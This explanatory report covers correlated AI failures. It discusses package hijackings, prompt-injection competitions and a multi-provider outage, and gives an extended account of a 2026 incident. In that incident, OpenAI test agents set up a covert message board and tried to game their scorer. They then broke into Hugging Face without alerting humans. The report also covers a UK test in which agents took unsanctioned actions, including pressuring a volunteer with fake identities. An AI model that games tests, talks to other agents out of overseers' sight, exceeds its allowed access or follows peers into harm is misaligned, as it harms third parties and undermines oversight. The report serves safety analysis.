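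The discovery was partly luck. A plugin in Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, had installed LiteLLM because another package needed it. A bug then made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. Without the bug, the malware would have run silently, according to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

These attacks combine a common cause with contagion. A compromised package reaches many computers at once, and the tokens on those computers let the attackers compromise further packages. The Shai-Hulud worm automates this process. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes how the worm appeared on 8 October 2026 in a package for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. The isolation didn't protect the developer's computer, because the worm ran there during installation.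 If it found publishing tokens, it tried to release infected versions of the developer's packages.

### Malicious text that agents read

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or bug report that an agent will read. The attacker may be able to take control of the agent this way without installing anything, because language models often can't reliably distinguish such instructions from the ones their users gave them.

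The case of Cline, a coding agent, shows how one agent's mistake could reach thousands of computers. In December 2025 its maintainers set up Claude to sort incoming bug reports and gave it permission to run commands. Anyone on GitHub could submit a report and use it to try to give Claude instructions. Rizwan (2026) explains in the maintainers' report, *Post-mortem*, that an attacker could use this weakness to reach the credentials for publishing Cline.

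On 17 February 2026 someone used an exposed token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't requested. The release stayed available for about eight hours and was downloaded over 4,000 times, according to ThreatCluster's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised, Installs OpenClaw on Developer Machines*. The maintainers found no malicious code in the release, so the harm was slight, but the same person could have used the token to publish malware.

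An attack that works on one company's model may also work on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. The competition tested 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed to it directly.

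Zou and colleagues then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on many others, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. One attack, with only the requested action changed, worked in 45% to 58% of the settings on three Gemini models and in 33% on two models from other companies. Zou and colleagues saw a risk of "correlated failures across different AI systems" in these results.

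A later competition measured transfer between models in more detail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To count as successful, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stricter test makes these rates hard to compare with the 2025 results.

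The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. But none of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One participant found a set of nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

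Because of this asymmetry, an attack that beats a stronger model would probably also beat a weaker one, so adding a second supplier's weaker model as a check would offer little protection. Switching to a more robust model would stop most attacks that work on weaker models. An attacker who can beat the strongest model has a good chance of reaching most of the market, since three providers dominate it.

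A low success rate can also be misleading when many agents read the same text. In the second competition, successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when researchers repeated them on the same model. Suppose that 1% of malicious texts can work on a model, and that each of those works half the time. An agent obeys a malicious text 0.5% of the time on average. But two copies of the model reading the same text both obey it 0.25% of the time, which is a hundred times as often as if they were independent and gives a correlation of about 0.5. If 10,000 copies read the same malicious text, usually none will obey it, but about one text in a hundred will affect some 5,000 of them.

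Both competitions were easier for attackers than real life. In the 2026 competition, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. They could also adapt attacks that had worked on one model to another, which may have made the models look more alike. The sample of 44 attacks was also small. Still, Cline's experience shows that a stranger can sometimes supply text to an agent that has valuable permissions.

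### Whether shared software also means faster repairs

The usual case for standardising, that more users find faults sooner, applies to these attacks too, and a registry can block a malicious version for everyone at once. Recent response times give this argument some support:

| Compromised tool | Date | Time until blocked or replaced | Reach | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | August 2025 | about 4 hours | 6 million installs in a normal week | over 1,700 users' secrets leaked |
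| Cline | February 2026 | about 8 hours | over 4,000 downloads | unwanted program installed |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 downloads | theft of credentials, number of victims unknown |
| Tensorlake package | October 2026 | detected in 11 minutes, removal time not given | 12,000 downloads in a normal week | unclear |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | October 2026 | about 11 hours | up to 5,000 users | unclear |
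| Microsoft's Agent Framework | November 2026 | 31 minutes, then 8 minutes for a second version | perhaps 150 downloads | unclear |

The figures for the Claude Code extension come from Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*. The malicious version tried to open remote access to developers' computers, as Arghire (2026) also reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*. The download figure for Microsoft's package, from TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, is an estimate based on normal traffic.

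Two of the three autumn cases were detected much faster than the earlier ones, but six incidents are too few to establish a trend. Three security companies caught the malicious Microsoft releases, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). PyPI now blocks packages automatically when enough trusted reporters flag them, but blocking Telnyx, which attackers compromised around the same time as LiteLLM, still took 3 hours 42 minutes.

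Malicious versions of a popular package draw a faster response, but they also spread faster. The malicious LiteLLM versions were downloaded about 780 times a minute. If PyPI had blocked them after 31 minutes, as it did with Microsoft's first release, they would still have been downloaded about 24,000 times. Attackers can also interfere with the response. According to Integrity360, the LiteLLM attackers flooded the public discussion of the attack with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it.

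Waiting before installing new versions would help more. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore versions published in the last few days. Like the staged release that CrowdStrike lacked, it gives others time to find faults. A three-day cooldown would have been long enough in every case where the removal time is known. Cooldowns work less well if everyone waits and nobody examines new versions, though security companies scan many of them without relying on victims' reports. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so some update tools exempt them by default.

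Blocking a package doesn't disable credentials that have already been stolen. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the public copies, and attackers used some of them in the second wave. Wiz contacted more than 50 major affected organisations, most of which hadn't known about the leak. GitHub then cancelled leaked tokens in bulk, and the share that still worked fell from nearly 80% to about 5% within roughly a day. This is probably the best evidence that a shared platform can speed up repairs, because GitHub could act without waiting for each victim. At the time of Wiz's report, more than 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked.

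Cline's maintainers took much longer to act on a warning. A researcher privately reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but they did nothing until he published it on 9 February. They removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The attack came eight days later. Users of shared software can all get the same fix, but someone still has to make it and apply it correctly.

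After these attacks, Nx, LiteLLM and Cline replaced long-lived publishing tokens, which attackers can steal and use later, with systems that issue short-lived credentials for each release. But a flaw in a shared system can expose many packages at once. Adebayo (October 2026) reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that a fault in npm's system for issuing these credentials had exposed packages with 10 million downloads.

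Weaknesses in a model take longer to fix than a bad package. A provider can replace its model for all customers at once, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but it first needs a better model. The rate at which the best commercial models invent package names had hardly changed in about two years. Resistance to malicious text may be improving faster. In the 2026 tests, the collected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap arises because some of the attacks were selected for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for beating Gemini 3 Pro.

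Detecting and removing malware quickly matters most if it destroys data instead of stealing it. In certain circumstances, the worm in the Tensorlake package could wipe a victim's home directory if someone cancelled a token it had stolen, which is normally a sensible response. If a package deleted files on installation and was downloaded as often as LiteLLM, it would have about 8,600 downloads in the 11 minutes that researchers took to detect the Tensorlake release. Removing it would protect everyone who had not yet installed it, but those who had would need backups that the malware couldn't reach.

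## The simultaneous outage of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. The services belong to three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI). Many companies rely on a second provider as a backup for their agents, and for part of that morning the backup was failing too.

### What failed and when

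According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Anthropic began reporting errors at about 13:23 UTC (6:23 a.m. in California), and SpaceXAI's status page lists 13:30 as the start of Grok's outage. OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error starting at 14:43 had made ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex unavailable for some users.

| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
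|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble began (UTC) | 13:23 | 13:30 | 14:43 |
| Trouble ended (UTC) | 16:16 | 17:07 | main fix 15:17, all clear 16:55 |
| What failed | seven models, on the website, the API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | website, mobile apps, API, Grok on X | 15 parts of ChatGPT, including login and search, and four parts of Codex |
| Cause the company gave | "infrastructure issue" | outage at its Memphis computing centre | routing error |

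Claude recovered gradually. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status entries, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause by 13:41 and that only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing by 15:25. OpenAI's status page recorded another period of ChatGPT errors after the fix at 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows that OpenAI closed the incident at 16:55.

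All three services had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, from 14:43 to 15:17, and perhaps for an hour and a half if ChatGPT's later errors count. Many requests probably still succeeded, because the companies reported higher error rates, not a complete loss of service.

OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, also lists Google's Gemini among the affected chatbots. Users complained about Gemini, but Google never confirmed a general outage. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*, Google acknowledged only a problem with newly created API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model.

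The companies said little about causes. Anthropic did not explain its infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI did not say what had gone wrong in Memphis. OpenAI named the routing error on the day but not its cause, and has since marked its incident page "Write-up published".

### The Memphis data centres

Shared computing capacity is the most likely explanation for the failures of Claude and Grok. Anthropic uses both of SpaceXAI's large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In May 2026 it agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the code editor Cursor share Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceXAI didn't say which site had failed, but the outage probably involved Colossus 2, because it stopped Grok and Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1.

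Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Claude's problems began within seven minutes of Grok's. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude users saw "529 Overloaded" errors. Such errors would be expected if Anthropic had suddenly lost some of its servers.

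None of this proves the connection. Claude users had seen the same error message on 24 August, as The Next Web's *Claude outage hits multiple models again* reports, so the message isn't specific to a problem in Memphis. Claude also failed seven minutes before Grok, although that gap means little because each company decides when to record an incident. Claude then recovered 51 minutes before Grok. Anthropic may have moved its traffic to other data centres, since it also rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or it may have had a different problem.

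The Memphis sites don't explain ChatGPT's outage, because Epoch AI doesn't list OpenAI as a user of either. A fault at a large cloud or network company could have caused all three outages. But according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, denied having any significant problem.

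### Whether displaced users overloaded ChatGPT

Some people suggested on X that users who had lost Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. Something similar may have happened in June 2024. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes how the AI search engine Perplexity ran out of capacity after a surge in requests while ChatGPT and Claude were both down.

The timeline fits this explanation poorly. Programs can switch providers in seconds and people in minutes, but ChatGPT's routing error began 80 minutes after Claude's trouble did. A delayed overload is possible, because normal demand was also rising as the American working day began. But when OpenAI applied its fix at 15:17, Grok was still down and Claude had only partly recovered. Most of the displaced users would still have needed a substitute then, so their numbers alone can't have stopped ChatGPT.

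A routing error and an overload can still occur together. In an earlier outage, OpenAI changed its routing settings and accidentally sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, which then failed. On 3 September, extra demand might have exposed a fault in the routing, or led engineers to redirect traffic and make a mistake. There is no direct evidence of either. Complaints about ChatGPT began on the outage-reporting site Downdetector at about 14:30, slightly before the start time OpenAI gave, but this is only weak, indirect evidence.

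### How unlikely a coincidence would be

ChatGPT has so many incidents that some are bound to overlap with other providers' outages. Pingoru's *ChatGPT Outage History* (2026) counts 30 in August and September, or about one every 49 hours. On 3 September, Claude or Grok had problems for 3 hours 44 minutes. The chance that at least one ChatGPT incident would start in a window of that length is about 7%.

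Coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for the overlap between Claude and Grok. If Claude has incidents about as often as ChatGPT, the chance of a Claude incident starting within seven minutes of Grok's is about 0.5%.

However, the 7% figure may understate how unusual ChatGPT's outage was. The outage drew more than 340,000 reports on Downdetector, the most for any ChatGPT outage in over a year. If ChatGPT has only one outage that large a year, and Claude and Grok have 20 outages a year between them that are as long as this one, the chance that the large ChatGPT outage starts during one of those 20 is less than 1%.

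There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. People are more likely to report a problem when AI outages are already in the news, and Pulsetic lists the ChatGPT incident as minor and Claude's as major. Outages may also cluster at certain times of day. In *AI and Outage Risks*, aicentral quotes users who had noticed that Claude often fails when the American working day begins. If large outages happen only in the eight busiest hours of weekdays, the chance rises from under 1% to nearly 4%. Providers with entirely separate systems could then fail together more often than expected by chance, because they all come under strain in the same hours.

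SpaceXAI confirmed the outage at the Memphis site and Grok's dependence on that site. The same outage probably caused Claude's problems, but no one has confirmed this. A separate routing fault is the simplest explanation for ChatGPT's problems that fits the times.

### What happens when everyone switches

Suppose three providers of equal size normally run at 60% of capacity. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, the load on each rises to 90% of capacity, which it can handle. If two fail and all their users switch to the third, its load rises to 180% of capacity, and it can serve at most 56% of requests.

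The third provider exceeds its capacity once more than a third of the displaced users switch to it. Most programs automatically retry failed requests, which adds to the load. If each failed request is retried once, the load settles at 300% of capacity and two thirds of all attempts fail. To take in all the displaced users safely, each provider would have to run at a third of its capacity on normal days, leaving two thirds of its expensive chips idle.

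A company can easily overlook this when it tests its backup. Switching its agents to the second provider works in the test because every other company's agents are still using their usual provider. In a real outage, thousands of companies may follow the same sensible plan within the same few minutes. Reserved capacity would help, but only if the provider hasn't promised the same spare servers to customers who will all need them at once.

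Even without overload, a second provider is a less effective backup if its outages are correlated with the first's, just as a second agent is a less effective check if its errors are correlated with those of the agent it checks. Two providers that are each down 1% of the time would both be down for about 53 minutes a year if their outages were independent, but for about nine and a half hours if the correlation were 0.1.

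### Infrastructure that customers cannot see

Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, argues that a second provider works as a backup only if it doesn't share infrastructure with the first. Companies can't easily check this from outside, and it can change without notice. A company that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve had two fairly separate suppliers until Anthropic began renting space in Memphis, after which both might depend on the same site. Cursor customers could have been exposed in more than one way, because Cursor blamed its problems that day on Grok and Claude and also uses Colossus 2.

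Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies can't judge how likely such an event is to recur unless providers explain their failures. He recommended using several models, but also mapping the infrastructure they run on.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 was a clearer case of a common cause. A fault in an automated system left a central database service in Northern Virginia without a valid network address. Many other Amazon services depended on that database, so the failure spread, and the disruption lasted most of a day. It affected ChatGPT along with banks, games and messaging apps, and their customers had little reason to think these services had anything in common.

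OpenAI had a smaller outage of this kind on 23 July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic in one region from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. Service recovered at 11:16 a.m., but the provider's automatic protection against traffic floods then caused a second disruption, which lasted until 2:26 p.m. The protection may have misclassified returning users' traffic as an attack.

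Other outages began inside a single company. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced its models' capacity for about half an hour (OpenAI, 2026). On 25 July, OpenAI introduced routing changes that didn't work with a service already in use, and some users lost access twice in one night. These incidents make it more plausible that the routing error of 3 September was OpenAI's own.

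Claude's outages in March and June 2026 were of this more contained kind. On 3 March its Opus 4.6 model failed on and off for seven and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The disruption on 2 June was broader and also affected the API and Claude Code. Late that evening, OpenAI had a disruption of more than two hours (OpenAI, 2026). Customers who could switch providers presumably fared better on those days than in September, when several providers failed at once, even though the March outage lasted more than twice as long as Claude's in September.

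### What stopped working

Little evidence exists on how the September outage affected companies that rely on agents. Claude Code and Codex both had errors, and Cornelißen notes that people using coding agents had no obvious alternative. But no company seems to have published a count of failed tasks or lost hours. The University of Iowa told its staff and students that it had not observed any direct impact on campus users.

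Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, lists more concrete consequences in its article on the June outage. When a model provider fails, programmers lose their AI assistants, and the bots that sort customer support requests stop working, as do data pipelines that need a model to interpret text. Thoughtworks presents these as typical but doesn't measure any of them.

Press reports on the September outage mention no hospital, emergency line, payment system or power company that lost service. Companies don't always disclose such problems, so some may have gone unreported. However, the effects of the CrowdStrike update on airports and hospitals were obvious within hours, and an AI outage that did comparable harm would have been hard to miss. The September outage probably did less harm because few essential services depended on these models from minute to minute. It also lasted only three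 hours, which inconvenienced people who used coding agents, but most of the delayed work could resume the same afternoon.

### When stopping is dangerous

An agent that stops is usually less dangerous than one that acts wrongly, because its owner soon notices and the work is only delayed. Replit's agent, by contrast, kept working and deleted a live database. For this reason, engineers often design machines to halt when something goes wrong, but halting is safe only if the system can be left as it is.

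An outage may stop an agent in the middle of a change, for instance after it has removed a server's old settings but before it has installed the new ones. If 10,000 agents are working and each is in such a state 1% of the time, a sudden outage would leave about 100 systems broken at once. The usual protection is to keep the old version running until the new one works, or to group the steps so that either all take effect or none do.

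Stopping is also dangerous when the agent is a safeguard. If an agent watches a network for intruders and raises an alarm when it finds one, its operators can't tell an outage from a night without intruders, because no alarm sounds in either case. A separate program that raises an alarm whenever the agent fails to report can solve this if it doesn't rely on the same model.

The third danger grows over time as organisations replace most of the people who did a job, because they can't bring those people back for a short outage. Hospitals got through the CrowdStrike outage partly because their staff could still work on paper. If agents came to dispatch ambulances or approve urgent prescriptions, even a short outage could lead to deaths unless enough trained people were on duty.

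Switching automatically to another model can avoid these problems, but it can also cause an agent that would have stopped to act wrongly instead. Thoughtworks warns that a different model may give different results, so a company has to keep testing its system with every model it might use. It suggests running the same model on another host as one way to avoid this. The risk is probably greatest when a substitute takes over a half-finished task with instructions written for another model. A harness could let the substitute read files and draft changes, but hold any deletion or payment until a person has checked it.

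## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did the same harmful thing together, rather than stopping work as they would in an outage. They were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing site of that name.

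Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers a longer period, including the warnings before the attack.

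The METR team couldn't read all this material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read it for them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries left out that an action was plainly malicious. METR's counts are therefore approximate, and its account may be too favorable to the agents.

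### How the behaviour spread

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. Each agent worked in its own closed environment, but all fetched software packages from the same internal store. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents. Some had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and many of these agents started looking for ways to cheat.

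On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the shared store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the second agent.

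Most of the agents' work was an attempt to fool the program that would score the test. They turned to Hugging Face because they hoped data stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

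According to OpenAI, the agents went from one compromised process to administrator-level access in several clusters of Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. This was a serious breach of one company, but nobody has reported that it interrupted an essential service.

### Detection and shutdown

The biggest drop in activity came at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down, but doesn't know what it was. The drop was probably unrelated to anyone noticing the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

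Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI discovered its involvement through a separate alert on 19 July about suspicious activity in its research systems. On 20 July, nine days after the first break-in, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face and stopped the test.

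OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. Agents had been leaving notes for each other in the package store since May, and an OpenAI team noticed that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and its improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it went down. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed testing on 7 July.

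Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood the significance of the message board. Each alert led to a technical investigation, but nobody treated the agents' joint behaviour as the problem until 20 July.

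### The shared model and the shared goal

The agents could have behaved alike because they ran on the same model and had the same goal (a common cause), or because they influenced each other through messages (contagion). The reports contain good evidence of both.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and improvised communication between agents. Every copy of the model would have had the same tendencies.

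The strongest evidence for a common cause comes from OpenAI's response to the July outage. On 6 July it replaced the package store, which it says erased all the old messages. Testing resumed the next day, and within about 20 hours of the first runs that METR could see, new agents were again communicating through the store. They couldn't have learned this from the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, so its copies may all have learned the idea in training.

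Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. Two of them invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. The first agent's mailbox stayed empty, and METR believes the second agent didn't know about it. A third agent later inspected a mailbox and explicitly copied the idea. The convention therefore arose through a common cause and then spread by contagion.

Use of the board also depended on the task, and agents that could do theirs mostly stayed off it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

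### What the messages added

A common cause can explain why many agents were looking for a way to cheat, but not easily why hundreds of them turned to the same company on the same morning. They had been working on several different schemes before 11 July and changed direction after one agent posted its discovery and another reproduced it. They also used messages to share credentials and divide up the work. METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran.

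METR had Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 25 as having a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents, with some agents counted under more than one reason. The researchers didn't check the labels closely. On these figures, most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for a goal they already had, not because another agent told them to, although they learned of the opportunity only from the board.

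Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The example of other agents could outweigh these concerns. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like the conformity bias that Reid and colleagues had warned about. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

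Agents could also use messages to discourage each other from acting. One agent had access to someone's email account and asked the board whether it should write to a real researcher to request data. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan.

The agents' similarity probably made the messages more effective. METR noticed that agents often understood terse messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the sender and the reader were copies of the same model with similar tasks. If so, the model and the messages made each other more dangerous, and the blame can't simply be divided between them. Measuring their separate effects would require running the same agents with and without the board, which METR couldn't do because OpenAI had deactivated the research model.

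### False beliefs on the board

The agents' mistake about the scorer led to much of the harm. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had read a public paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed, and would then have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

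The agent that started the board passed this false belief to its successor in a message, but any copy that read the same paper might have drawn the same conclusion. The transcripts don't show how many agents would have made the mistake alone.

The agents did correct some other errors. When their environments began resetting without explanation, some agents blamed a lack of memory, but this theory lost support as others reported resets with no memory problem. One agent predicted the time of the next wave of resets from very little evidence, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. A similar prediction did more damage because it persuaded several agents to rush their plans, and the predicted wave never came.

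Feedback probably explains the difference. Any agent could observe a reset and report it, whereas the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Agents in Rahman and colleagues' data also recovered from mistakes far more often when a failing test exposed the error. The cases from the board are anecdotes, though, and can't show how often agents spread false beliefs or correct them.

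### The agents that did not join

About 500 agents used the board but didn't take part in the attack. METR doesn't break this group down, but its other figures suggest that most of them weren't running during the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, so at most about 50 didn't. The other 450 or so non-participants must have left earlier or arrived later. METR found that agents arriving during the attack joined very quickly, so most of the 450 more likely left before it began.

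The model may also have affected whether an agent joined the attack. Sol accounts for 122 (about 10%) of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for use of the board, but only about 5% of the attackers. Taken at face value, these figures imply that roughly 30% of the Sol agents joined, compared with about 60% of those on the research model. This is weak evidence, because the 5% is a rounded estimate and the Sol agents may have run at different times from the others.

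Very few agents held back out of conscience. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part in it. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials.

The 90% figure applies to agents that had found the board, most of which had impossible tasks and were already trying to cheat, so it can't be generalized to all copies of the model. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% of them used the board and 3.5% attacked Hugging Face.

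### The UK institute's 122 runs

Copies of one model varied much more in a British test two weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all in only 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

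| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, so copies of one model don't all fail together, even on the same kind of challenge. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can lead to a different plan. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to think the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

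The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. Nothing in the institute's account suggests that this grew into a group of hundreds. The institute ran far fewer agents, and its security team stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but by then the behaviour had gone on for three days.

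The 21% doesn't reveal how strongly the copies' failures are correlated, because estimating that would take many tests under different conditions.

### How far the tests resemble commercial use

Both organisations wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so they switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI's agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that its commercial coding agent has. Some had far larger budgets than customers can buy, and the model that led the attack was never meant for release.

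OpenAI has since tested its commercial safeguards in preliminary experiments. Adding the standard harness and instructions reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is itself a model, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. OpenAI was evaluating its own products, and a reviewer can miss the same problems as the agent it reviews. The results are still a good reason not to apply the July participation rates to customers' agents.

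Safeguards can have an even larger effect when agents influence each other. Suppose each misbehaving agent draws in *R* others on average, and each of those draws in *R* more. If *R* is below 1, one agent that starts misbehaving by itself leads to

total misbehaving agents = 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

At *R* = 0.9 the total is 10. A safeguard that halves *R* reduces the total to 1.8, and if it also halves the number of agents that start misbehaving, the overall reduction is elevenfold. If *R* is above 1, the behaviour can keep spreading until there are no more agents to reach, which is roughly what happened on the board on 11 July. Closing the channel between agents would lower *R* without changing the model.

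Some features of the incident are common outside testing. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model, and companies routinely let many agents share a package store, a code repository or a document system where one agent can leave text for another. The behaviour also occurred outside cybersecurity tasks. The first note OpenAI found, in May, came from an agent in training that was missing a protein database file and asked whether anyone else could upload it.

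Commercial agents also meet impossible tasks, such as a request that depends on a broken link, but thousands of them rarely do so at the same moment with the same goal, as OpenAI's agents did. Agents that run at different times can still influence each other through text left in a shared system. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access.

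## Automated selling in simulated and real markets

Markets are a good place to study synchronised responses because traders can all see the price and react to it without communicating. If many of them use programs that sell when prices fall, each sale can lower the price and trigger more sales. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, needed a message board before hundreds of them attacked the same target.

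### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and regained most of the loss within the hour. Investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

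At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours.

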